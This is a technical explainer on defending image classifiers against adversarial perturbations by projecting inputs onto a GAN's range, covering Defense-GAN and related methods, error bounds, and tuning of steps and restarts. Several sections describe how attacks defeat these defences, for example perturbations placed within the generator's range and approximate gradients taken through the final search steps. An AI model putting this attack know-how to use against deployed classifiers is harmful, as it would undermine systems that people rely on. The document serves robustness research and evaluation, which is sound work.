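# Using GAN inversion to recover clean images from adversarially perturbed ones: procedures, convergence guarantees and limits

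## Adversarial perturbations, generators and the projection idea

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn to produce images resembling a collection of examples. One of them, the generator, turns a short list of numbers into an image. GAN inversion takes an image and searches for the numbers from which the generator would produce the closest match. It is mainly used for photo editing, because adjusting the numbers for a face can change its age or expression. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys dozens of these methods.

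The same search can protect image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. An inversion-based defence finds the closest image that the generator can produce, and the classifier labels that image instead of the suspect one. The best-known version is *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018). Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

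### Perturbations and budgets

Let x be a clean image, written as a vector with one entry per pixel, and let δ be the change an attacker adds, so that the classifier receives x' = x + δ. The change is an adversarial perturbation if the classifier mislabels x' but a person would give both images the same label. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) include both conditions in their formal definition by treating the human annotator as a second classifier whose answer must not change.

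There is no formula for what a person would see, so researchers usually replace the condition on human perception with a limit on the size of δ. This limit is called the attack budget ε, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels.

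Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, give perturbation budgets for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. Their undefended classifier labels 98.99% of clean digits correctly. The table shows its accuracy under attack and the largest ℓ2 length each budget permits when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

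| Norm | Budget ε | Greatest ℓ2 length of δ | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.03% |
| ℓ2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 44.13% |
| ℓ1 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 41.98% |

The lengths in the third column can be calculated from the budgets. An ℓ∞ attacker may change all 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives a length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. An ℓ1 attacker maximizes the length by flipping ten pixels from black to white, which gives √10 ≈ 3.2. The ℓ∞ budget is numerically the smallest, but it allows by far the longest perturbation, and the classifier is also damaged most under it.

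A norm budget is only a proxy for whether two images look the same to a person. Rando and colleagues write that robustness within the norm ball that budget defines is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

### Attacks and attackers

Three attacks recur throughout the literature on inversion defences.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss: δ = ε · sign(∇L).
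- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of that kind, usually from a random starting point, and after each one moves the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where the function f pushes the image towards a wrong label and c sets the balance.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues established PGD as a standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They inferred that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in late 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*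 (2025).

What an attacker knows matters as much as the algorithm they use. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the classifier's outputs. They can still use those outputs to train a substitute classifier and attack that instead, and the resulting images often fool the original too. They can also search for adversarial images using queries alone, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) says typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that white-box attackers can use these black-box methods too, since they don't have to use the gradients.

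Sources differ on whether "white-box" includes knowledge of the defence. NIST and Samangouei and colleagues include it. Thaker and colleagues use the term for access to the network's parameters, and they compute their attacks on the classifier alone, without the inversion step in front of it. It is safer to keep this narrow sense and to call an attack "adaptive" when the attacker also knows the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the usual definition of an adaptive attack, in which the attacker constructs the attack after the defence is completely specified, uses full knowledge of it, and is restricted only by the threat model (here, the budget).

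Only adaptive attacks test a defence properly. A defence may stop an attack just by garbling the gradients that the attack follows, leaving as many harmful perturbations as before. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

### Generators and their range

The generator G takes a latent code z, a vector of often around 100 numbers, and returns an image G(z). Training begins with random codes, normally drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The generator turns them into images. The second network, the discriminator D, receives these images along with real ones and estimates for each the probability that it is real. The training procedure then alternates between two updates: one improves D at telling the two kinds apart, and the other changes G so that D makes more mistakes. Both updates act on a single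 objective,

min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random codes. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, show what this amounts to. If D is as good as it can be, the objective equals, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated images, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By lowering the objective, G brings its output closer to the real distribution. Defense-GAN uses a variant, the Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the logarithms with plain scores and trains more stably.

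After training, the defence needs only the generator. Training does not produce a map from images back to codes, so inversion has to search for a code, typically by minimising the squared distance ‖G(z) − x'‖² over z. Because G is a non-linear network, this problem is generally non-convex, so a downhill search may stop at a code that is not the best one.

The range of the generator is the set of all images G(z). If the latent vector z has 100 numbers, the output can vary in only 100 independent ways, whereas a 784-pixel image can vary in 784. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, for networks built from the usual layers, the range lies in a countable union of manifolds (curved surfaces of possibly many dimensions) whose dimension is at most that of the latent space. If the latent space has fewer dimensions than the image, the range therefore has zero volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no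 area.

Real photographs probably also form a thin set, but a different one from the generator's range. Two thin surfaces in general position either don't meet or meet in a set that is negligible within each, so a real image would have zero probability of lying exactly in the range. Arjovsky and Bottou saw signs of this when they trained a GAN for up to 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator separated real from generated images almost perfectly, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even when the generated images looked very good. The range may also have too few dimensions to cover the data, and *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) argues that this is very likely in practice.

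The representation gap, γ, is the distance from a clean image to the nearest image in the range. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, estimated it by inverting unaltered test images. For MNIST, they used a generator with 20 latent dimensions from a variational autoencoder, which plays the same role as a GAN's generator. The average squared error was 0.005 per pixel, or 3.9 over 784 pixels, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 2.0. For a GAN trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, with pixel values from −1 to 1, the average squared error was 0.020 per pixel. Even on MNIST, the gap is about as large as the ℓ2 attack budget in the table above.

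### The hope behind the defence

Samangouei and colleagues expect clean images to lie close to the generator's range, because the generator learned from clean images. They expect a perturbed image to lie further away, because the generator was not trained to reproduce perturbations. If so, projecting x' onto the range, which means moving it to the nearest point there, should remove most of δ and preserve the image's content. The distance moved, called the residual, might also reveal that an attack took place.

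The first part of this has some theoretical backing. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that the average distance from a clean image to the generator's range shrinks towards zero during training, provided that the networks have enough capacity and training reproduces the data distribution. The measured gaps show that actual generators fall short of these ideal conditions. For the second part, that projection removes the perturbation, Samangouei and colleagues offer a hypothesis and experiments but no proof. A generator simple enough to work out by hand shows when the hypothesis holds.

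### A linear generator

Take G(z) = Wz, where W is a matrix with 784 rows and 100 columns, and the columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The range is now a flat 100-dimensional subspace. Inversion has an exact solution, z = Wᵀx', so there is no search to go wrong. Suppose also that the clean image lies in the range, which makes γ zero. The reconstruction is then

G(z) = WWᵀ(x + δ) = x + WWᵀδ.

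The clean image comes through untouched. What survives of the perturbation is WWᵀδ, its shadow on the subspace.

If δ is random noise with variance s² in every pixel, its expected squared length is 784s². Its projection onto the 100-dimensional subspace has an expected squared length of 100s², because each of the subspace's 100 perpendicular directions contributes s². Projection therefore keeps on average 100/784 = 12.8% of the noise's squared length, or about 36% of its length. Noise of length 2.0 shrinks to about 0.7.

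In *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) start their theory of denoising from the same calculation and point out a tradeoff. A generator with fewer latent dimensions removes more noise (with 20 instead of 100, projection would keep only 2.6% of the noise's squared size), but if the clean image does not fit the smaller range, projection also removes part of the image.

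Instead of choosing δ at random, an attacker can set δ = Wv for some vector v, so that the perturbation lies in the range. Then WWᵀδ = δ, so projection leaves the perturbation unchanged, and one of length 2.0 still has length 2.0 afterwards. In the linear case with γ = 0, the residual equals the length of the part that projection removed. That length is zero here, as it is for a clean image, so the defence cannot distinguish the two.

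An attack computed against the classifier alone falls between these extremes. It follows the classifier's gradient, so it isn't random, but it isn't aimed at the generator's range either. The geometry doesn't determine how much of the perturbation survives projection. This is one reason why good results against such attacks are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the generator.

### How far the reconstruction can lie from the clean image

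There is no exact formula for a curved range and an imperfect search, but the triangle inequality gives a bound. All distances here are ℓ2, so a budget in another norm has to be converted first, as in the table above. Besides γ and ε, the bound involves the optimisation shortfall τ, which is how much further the reconstruction is from x' than the closest image in the range is.

1. Some image in the range lies within γ of x, by the definition of γ.
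2. The attacker moved x by at most ε, so that same image lies within γ + ε of x'.
3. The best image in the range is at least as close to x' as that one. The search misses the best distance by τ, so its reconstruction lies within γ + ε + τ of x'.
4. Going from x' back to x costs at most another ε.

The reconstruction therefore lies within **γ + 2ε + τ** of the clean image.

The budget ε appears twice in the bound because the perturbation can move the starting point away from x and also make a wrong part of the range look as close as the right one. Both effects can reach full size at once. For example, if the clean image lies at 0 on a straight line, two images in the range may lie at −γ and γ + 2ε. When the attacker moves the input to ε, both are γ + ε away, and a search that returns the second has an error of exactly γ + 2ε. This cannot happen if the range is flat, because the gap between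 x and the range is then perpendicular to the part of the perturbation that survives projection, and the error of an exact search is at most γ + ε. The general bound is larger because a curved range can bend back towards the attacked image.

Bora and colleagues prove a similar bound for the harder problem of recovering an image from a limited number of random measurements. Their bound has the same three terms, with constants 6, 3 and 2 instead of 1, 2 and 1.

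The bound is numerically weak. With γ = 2.0 from the MNIST measurement and a perfect search, the ℓ2 budget of 2.0 gives a bound of 6.0. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows perturbations with ℓ2 length up to 8.4, which gives a bound of 18.8. Two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart, so the bound excludes very little at that budget.

The generator and its training determine γ, and the attacker determines ε within the threat model. Only τ depends on how well the search goes, so it is the only term a convergence proof can shrink. For example, the convergence theorem that Thaker and colleagues prove for GAN inversion assumes an unperturbed image that the generator can reproduce exactly, which sets γ and ε to zero.

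There is also evidence that τ was not the main problem to start with. When Bora and colleagues used the generator's own images as targets, which made γ zero, gradient descent recovered them almost perfectly. They concluded that most of the error on real images comes from the representation gap. This assumes the search works equally well on real images, which they could not check directly. They also did not test adversarial perturbations.

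Even a small bound on distance would guarantee a correct label only if the classifier correctly labelled every image in the generator's range within γ + 2ε + τ of x. An undefended classifier has to be right about every image within ε. The defence therefore more than doubles the radius, but the classifier has to label correctly only the small set of images that the generator can produce. This trade-off is worthwhile if that set contains few on-range adversarial examples, meaning images in the range that are close to a clean image but receive a different label. Their number depends on the classifier and the generator, so a faster or more reliable search does not reduce it.

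## Running the inversion: steps, restarts and stopping

Defense-GAN cleans an image before passing it to the classifier, a strategy called adversarial purification. Three other purification methods appeared shortly before it, in 2017, and each cleans its input differently.

### Earlier ways of cleaning an image

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) cleans an image in a single pass through an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns the image into an internal representation and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Meng and Chen train the autoencoder only on clean images and expect it to rebuild an attacked image as something closer to a clean one. They also train several autoencoders and pick one at random for each use, so that an attacker cannot tell which one to fool. When the attacker knew the autoencoder's weights, every adversarial image in their test fooled it.

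*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator that takes the attacked image as input instead of a random code. The generator learns from pairs of clean images and their FGSM-attacked versions. Its loss is a weighted sum of the squared pixel error against the clean image and a penalty for output that the discriminator can tell from clean images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this cut the classifier's error rate under FGSM from 96.3% to 2.8%. Under a different attack, which alters only the most influential pixels, the error rate was still 38.6%. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks"* (2017) later reported attacks that succeeded more than 99% of the time against MagNet and 100% of the time against APE-GAN.

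*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) uses a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The method goes through the image row by row and replaces each colour value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, that distance is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The procedure is greedy, since it never revises a pixel it has already set. Song and colleagues also tried a standard gradient-based optimiser, but it usually made the image less probable. The greedy version cleans 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second.

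Defense-GAN runs a new search for every image, as PixelDefend does, but it searches over latent codes instead of pixels. It needs no attacked images for training, unlike APE-GAN.

### The Defense-GAN procedure

Step 1 happens once, and steps 2 to 5 happen for every image.

1. Train a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's clean training images, without their labels, and keep the generator G.
2. When an image x' arrives, draw R random starting codes.
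3. From each starting code, take L gradient steps, z ← z − η∇‖G(z) − x'‖², where η is the step size.
4. Compare the R resulting images G(z) and keep the one with the smallest squared error.
5. Give that image to the classifier in place of x'.

Each search stops after L steps, with no test for convergence. In their main experiments on small images, Samangouei and colleagues use L = 200 steps and R = 10 restarts. Their published code also lets the user set the step size.

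### How many steps to take

Samangouei and colleagues varied L and R on MNIST under a black-box FGSM attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.3. The attacker trained the substitute classifier on 150 real images and on synthetic ones labelled by querying the target. The table gives accuracy with ten restarts and a classifier trained on reconstructions.

| Steps L (R = 10) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
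|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

A longer search always improved accuracy on clean images, but accuracy on attacked images peaked at around 400 to 800 steps and then fell. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the fall to the search fitting the attacked image x + δ, so that after enough steps the reconstruction begins to reproduce parts of the perturbation δ.

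The linear generator G(z) = Wz from the previous section shows how this can happen. There, all the columns of W had length one, and gradient descent would make equal progress along each of them. Now let the columns have different lengths but remain perpendicular. Starting from z = 0, the search recovers a fraction

1 − (1 − 2ηs²)^L

of whatever part of the input lies along a column of length s. With η = 0.05, the fractions for a column of length 1 and a column of length 0.1 are as follows.

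| Steps L | Recovered along the long column | Recovered along the short column |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 100% | 33% |
| 1600 | 100% | 80% |

If the codes are standard Gaussian, the generated images have variance s² along each column. A generator that matches the data therefore has long columns where clean images vary a lot and short ones where they vary little. A perturbation need not follow this pattern. A short search rebuilds most of the clean image but little of the perturbation along the short columns, while a long search rebuilds both. Stopping early therefore removes some of the perturbation that an exact projection would keep because it lies within the generator's range. Real generators are not linear, so this is only an analogy for what happened on MNIST.

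More steps normally reduce the optimisation shortfall τ and so tighten the bound γ + 2ε + τ. But the bound only limits the worst case. Accuracy under attack fell when the number of steps rose from 800 to 1600, because a better solution to the inversion problem can be harder for the classifier to label correctly.

The evidence for this late decline comes mainly from MNIST. The drop there from 93.3% to 90.8% is several times larger than the spread of 0.3 to 0.6 points that Samangouei and colleagues report, and the decline also occurs with a classifier trained on original images. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format, accuracy under attack rose from 40.4% at 25 steps to 55.2% at 800, then fell to 53.4% at 1600. The last two figures have spreads of 1.0 and 2.3 points, so the drop may be noise. With a classifier trained on original images, the longest search gave the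 best result on this dataset.

The best L also depends on whether the image has been attacked, which the defender does not know in advance. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R are critical to the defence and may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

### How many restarts to use

The number of restarts had a larger effect. These are the MNIST results for the same attack with 100 steps per search.

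| Restarts R (L = 100) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

With a single search (R = 1), the classifier mislabelled almost 30% of clean images, so most of the lost accuracy at that setting has nothing to do with the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues attribute it to the non-convexity of the squared error, which means a search can get stuck at a poor code (a local minimum). Searching from several starting points gives more chances of reaching a good minimum, and the best result is the one with the lowest squared error.

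Extra searches help less than they would if each had the same independent chance of success. If that chance were 70%, at least one search would succeed in 91% of cases with two searches and 99.8% with five. The measured clean accuracies were 86% with two and 95% with five. Some images are probably harder to invert than others, so several searches in a row fail on them. The reconstruction with the smallest error may also sometimes be misclassified.

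The total number of gradient steps is L × R, and for a given total, more, shorter searches did better than fewer, longer ones. With 2,000 steps, accuracy under attack was 94.6% for 20 searches of 100 steps and 92.1% for 10 searches of 200. With 500 steps, it was 85.2% for 10 searches of 50 steps and 82.0% for 5 searches of 100. Ten searches of 1,600 steps reached only 90.8%, with eight times as many steps in total as the best of these settings. The two sweeps gave clean accuracies of 97.3% and 98.1% for the same setting (L = 100, R = 10), so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

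### Recovering codes exactly

Lipton and Tripathi (2017), in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that a single search can be very reliable under easier conditions. They generated images from known codes, each made of 100 latent numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and ran gradient descent for 100,000 steps to recover them. They counted a recovery as successful if the mean squared difference between the true and recovered numbers was below a threshold.

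In Lipton and Tripathi's experiments, plain gradient descent succeeded in 98% of 1,000 trials at the strictest threshold, 0.0001. Standard clipping, which moves any number that leaves the allowed interval back to the nearest edge, raised this to 98.4%. In the remaining failures, some numbers had stuck at exactly −1 or 1. A random code almost never has a number exactly on the edge, so these values had to be wrong. Lipton and Tripathi therefore introduced stochastic clipping, which replaces a number that leaves the interval with a new random value from inside it. With this change, all 1,000 trials succeeded.

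They also tested images that did not come from the generator. When they inverted the same image 1,000 times with stochastic clipping, the recovered codes lay on average about 1,600 times closer together than random codes. When they added Gaussian noise to generated images, the error in the recovered code grew roughly in proportion to the noise. They did not test adversarial perturbations.

These results make it unclear whether single searches did so badly in Defense-GAN because they were trapped or because 100 steps were too few. Restarts help in both cases, since one starting code may lie close to a good solution. Samangouei and colleagues tried R = 1 only with 100 steps, so their sweeps do not separate the two explanations. Lipton and Tripathi's success does not prove that a longer search would have been enough, because the two studies used different generators and images.

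Stochastic clipping applies only when the latent values have fixed limits, which the more common Gaussian codes lack. Like any improvement to the search, it leaves the representation gap γ unchanged.

### Results across classifiers and datasets

With L = 200 and R = 10, Samangouei and colleagues tested eight combinations of target classifier and substitute under the same black-box attack. On MNIST, accuracy ranged from 21% to 80% without a defence, from 88% to 94% with Defense-GAN, and from 46% to 76% with MagNet. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the classifier's training data, beat Defense-GAN for two of the four classifiers, with 97% to 98%, but fell as low as 11% for another. Adversarial training had an advantage in this test because its attacked images came from FGSM with the same budget.

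On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN reached only 37% to 59% accuracy, compared with 21% to 51% without a defence. Accuracy depended strongly on the budget, as these results for one classifier with L = 400 and R = 10 show.

| ℓ∞ budget ε | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

Samangouei and colleagues blame the poor Fashion-MNIST results on the size of the perturbation budget and note that people also struggle to classify the images at ε = 0.3. If so, some of these perturbations are not adversarial in the sense defined earlier, because they change what a person would see.

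### Training the classifier on originals or reconstructions

The classifier in Defense-GAN always receives reconstructions, so training it on reconstructions too may help. Samangouei and colleagues expected this to make little difference, because a good enough generator should reproduce clean images almost exactly.

On MNIST, training the classifier on reconstructions and training it on originals gave similar accuracy. With L = 200 steps and R = 10 restarts, training on reconstructions gave 98.6% on clean images and 92.1% under attack, while training on originals gave 97.1% and 91.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy was 91.5% after training on reconstructions and 83.7% after training on originals. The difference grew when the search was less thorough. With a single restart of 100 steps, clean accuracy was 84.3% with reconstructions and 56.0% with originals. A classifier can evidently learn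 to handle the typical flaws of the reconstructions.

The advantage was less consistent under attack. Training on originals gave higher accuracy in five of the eight Fashion-MNIST combinations. Training on reconstructions also requires inverting the whole training set first, which would take about six hours for 50,000 images at the speed an independent test (described next) measured for Fashion-MNIST.

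### Running time

Samangouei and colleagues measured 0.137 seconds for a reconstruction with 50 steps and one restart on a single NVIDIA GeForce GTX Titan X graphics card. Ten restarts raised the time to 0.170 seconds and twenty to 0.209. Restarts added little time because they are independent and can run in parallel. Steps have to run one after another, so twice as many steps took about twice as long. A reconstruction with 200 steps and ten restarts took about 0.7 seconds.

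Parallel restarts save time only while the graphics card has spare capacity. *Defense-VAE* (2018), which proposes a faster alternative to Defense-GAN, timed Defense-GAN on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images and found that doubling the restarts increased the running time as much as doubling the steps.

| Steps L | Restarts R | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 442 |
| 400 | 10 | 875 |
| 200 | 20 | 876 |
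| 400 | 20 | 1,720 |

L × R is therefore the better measure of computation for a system that processes many images. *Invert and Defend* (2019) also uses this measure, and reduces R to one by having an encoder network supply the starting code.

*PuVAE* (2019) reports that Defense-GAN takes about 14.8 seconds to process a batch of 128 MNIST images. When limited to one second, Defense-GAN's accuracy was between 69% and 74% in the paper's four tests, far below what it reached with more time. An application that needs quick answers may have to use short searches and so make more errors.

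### Using the residual to detect attacks

Samangouei and colleagues propose to flag an image as attacked if its squared residual is too large:

‖G(z) − x'‖² > θ,

where θ is a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. To measure this trade-off, they computed the residual of every test image before and after a black-box FGSM attack and varied θ.

Detection worked well when L and R were large, and R, the number of restarts, mattered most. A failed search leaves a large residual even for a clean image, which then looks like an attacked one. Small budgets made detection difficult unless the defender accepted many false alarms.

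A rough calculation shows why. Bora and colleagues measured a gap of about 2.0 on MNIST with 20 latent dimensions. If the perturbation behaves like random noise, projection removes about 97% of its squared length. If it is also perpendicular to the existing gap, a full-size perturbation at ε = 0.3, which has length 8.4, raises the residual from 2.0 to about 8.5. At ε = 0.1 the length is 2.8, and the residual rises only to about 3.4. Some clean images will have residuals that high without any attack, because the generator reproduces some images less well than others.

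MagNet contains a similar detector based on the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Meng and Chen run the detector on a separate set of clean images and choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a set rate. This requires no attacked images, so it would also suit Defense-GAN. For attacks that leave a small reconstruction error, they add a second test that compares the classifier's output probabilities for the image before and after reconstruction. A large difference suggests an attack.

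Neither the threshold rule nor a better search helps against perturbations within the generator's range. Samangouei and colleagues tested detection only on FGSM perturbations, which are computed without using the generator.

### The original white-box results

Samangouei and colleagues also reported high accuracy against attackers who know the classifier, the generator and even the random starting codes. The table gives the range of accuracies across four classifiers, with L = 200 throughout, R = 10 for MNIST and R = 2 for CelebA. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The classifiers had to identify gender from these photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. RAND+FGSM takes a small random step before applying FGSM.

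| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, Defense-GAN | CelebA, no defence | CelebA, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 2–33% | 96–99% | 5–10% | 91–93% |
| RAND+FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 2–18% | 94–99% | 5–18% | 90–93% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 3–14% | 92–99% | 4–7% | 75–82% |

These figures are suspiciously good, because some classifiers were more accurate under white-box attacks than under black-box ones. One MNIST classifier was 98.8% accurate under white-box FGSM but 91% to 93% accurate under black-box FGSM with the same budget. On Fashion-MNIST, a classifier of the same design scored 87.9% against the white-box attack and 48% to 59% against the black-box one. Since a white-box attacker can also use black-box attacks, the white-box attacks in these experiments must have been far from the best available.

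The authors' explanation for the high accuracy is that an attacker cannot easily differentiate through the search. To follow the gradient of the whole system, the attacker has to know how the final code changes when the input x' changes. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the current code with respect to x'. It starts at zero, since the starting code does not depend on the input, and each search step updates it by

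J ← (I − ηH)J + 2ηAᵀ,

where A is the matrix of derivatives of G at the current code and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the squared error. After 200 steps, the result depends on 200 such matrices in a chain. Samangouei and colleagues argue that this computation becomes prohibitive as L grows.

As evidence, they cite one classifier's white-box accuracy, which was 98.8% with 200 steps but only 94.7% with 25. But 25 steps also produce worse reconstructions of clean images. In the MNIST sweep above, which used a different classifier, clean accuracy at 25 steps was 92.7%. Poor reconstruction could therefore account for the whole difference.

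The argument also concerns only the computation needed to get one particular gradient exactly, and an approximation that takes less computation may be enough for an attacker. Song and colleagues had defended PixelDefend on similar grounds. They found the unrolled procedure too deep for useful gradients, and spent about ten hours generating 100 attack images that failed to fool it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* then reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, from the 46% Song and colleagues had reported. The argument failed for Defense-GAN too. In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) obtained a usable gradient by differentiating through only about five steps near the end of the search.

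## Choosing the generator and the inversion method

The generator limits how good the reconstruction can be, and more steps and restarts only bring the search closer to that limit. The generator's range should contain a close match for every clean image but few images that also reproduce a perturbation. These two requirements conflict, as they do for the linear generator.

### How large the range should be

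At one extreme, a generator that produces only one image removes every perturbation, but the classifier then gives every input the same label. At the other, a generator that can produce every possible image has a representation gap γ of zero, but an exact search returns the attacked image x' itself, so the defence does nothing. This second generator still minimises the bound γ + 2ε + τ, which measures only distance to the clean image.

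Defense-GAN's results on CIFAR-10 show how much poor reconstructions can reduce accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already noted that the defence had not been shown to be effective on this dataset. In the experiments of *Invert and Defend*, a classifier labelled 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly without a defence, but only 44% after Defense-GAN had processed them. An FGSM attack on the classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so the reconstruction caused almost all of the loss.

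A more expressive generator reduces the gap. Much of the research on GAN inversion uses StyleGAN, a family of generators known for realistic faces. StyleGAN first uses a small network to turn the code z, which has 512 numbers, into another vector w of the same length. It then feeds w into every layer of the network that generates the image. The set of possible vectors w is called W. Inversion can search W for a single w, or search the extended space W+, which allows a different w for each layer.

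According to Xia and colleagues, a StyleGAN for images R pixels wide has 2 log₂R − 2 layers. If each layer's vector has 512 numbers, W+ has the following sizes.

| Image size | Colour values in the image | Layers | Numbers in a W+ code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | 18 | 9,216 | 0.3% |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 14 | 7,168 | 3.6% |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 8 | 4,096 | 133% |

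If the earlier calculation for a linear generator applied here, W+ would filter random noise out of large photographs better than the MNIST generator, whose 100-number code has 12.8% as many numbers as the image. At the size of CIFAR-10 images, a W+ code has more numbers than the image, so dimensions alone give no reason to expect filtering. The comparison also doesn't cover perturbations aimed at the generator's range.

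Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, tested what W+ can reproduce. They used a StyleGAN trained only on human faces to invert 25 images of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Their loss combined the squared pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares how the two images activate the layers of an image-recognition network. Searching W did not give reasonable results, but searching W+ reproduced faces very well and the other subjects reasonably well. The remaining loss was about 2.4 times as high for cats as for faces, 4.5 times for cars and 11 times for paintings.

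These results weaken the argument that a generator cannot reproduce what it never saw in training. Abdal and colleagues also inverted damaged photographs, and the reconstructions in W+ kept the damage. If a face had no nose, for example, its reconstruction had none either. However, the reconstructed faces were slightly smoothed and lacked minor details, so inversion in W+ might still remove some small perturbations. Abdal and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations.

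StyleGAN also receives random noise at each layer, which it uses for fine detail. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes a later version of the same inversion method that also optimises this noise to restore high-frequency features. Leaving the noise fixed is probably better for a defence, since optimising it gives the search another way to copy a fine-grained perturbation.

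A compromise is to enlarge the search space gradually. Poirier-Ginter and Lalonde (2023), in *Robust Unsupervised StyleGAN Image Restoration*, repair damaged photographs by inversion. They observe that searching W gives realistic images that match the input poorly, while W+ improves the match and harms realism. Their method therefore has three phases of 150 steps each:

1. Search for a single w, starting from the average one.
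2. Give each layer its own copy of the result and adjust the copies separately.
3. Give each convolution filter within a layer its own copy and adjust those.

Each step has a fixed length of 0.08 in the first phase, 0.02 in the second and 0.005 in the third. A vector can therefore move by at most 12, 3 and 0.75 in the respective phases, so the extra freedom allows only small corrections. This limits the search in a similar way to stopping early.

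The same settings worked for low resolution, missing regions, camera noise and compression artefacts. However, the method needs an approximate model of the damage, which it applies to G(w) before comparing the result with the input. An attacker chooses the perturbation, so the defender has no such model. Poirier-Ginter and Lalonde did not test the method against attacks.

### Images between the classes

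The shape of the generator's range matters as well as its size. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) argues that if a generator's codes come from a single Gaussian, its range has the wrong shape for data that falls into separate classes.

The space of codes is connected, meaning it is all one piece, and a continuous function maps a connected set to another connected set. The usual GAN generators are continuous, so their range is connected too. If the range contains both a 3 and an 8, it also contains a continuous path of images from one to the other, and some of these may not be digits.

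Jang and colleagues state a stronger result about probability densities. They model clean data as separate manifolds, one per class, with some random noise added. For a threshold λ, the superlevel set is the set of points where the density is at least λ. Their first theorem says that if the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, some threshold λ* gives a superlevel set that contains all the manifolds but never joins two of them in one piece. The second theorem concerns a continuous generator whose codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians:

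If the data has n_X classes and n_Z < n_X, the superlevel sets of the real and generated distributions at λ* have different numbers of connected pieces.

They conclude that some point has a density of at least λ* under the generator but less than λ* in the data. Inversion could return such a point.

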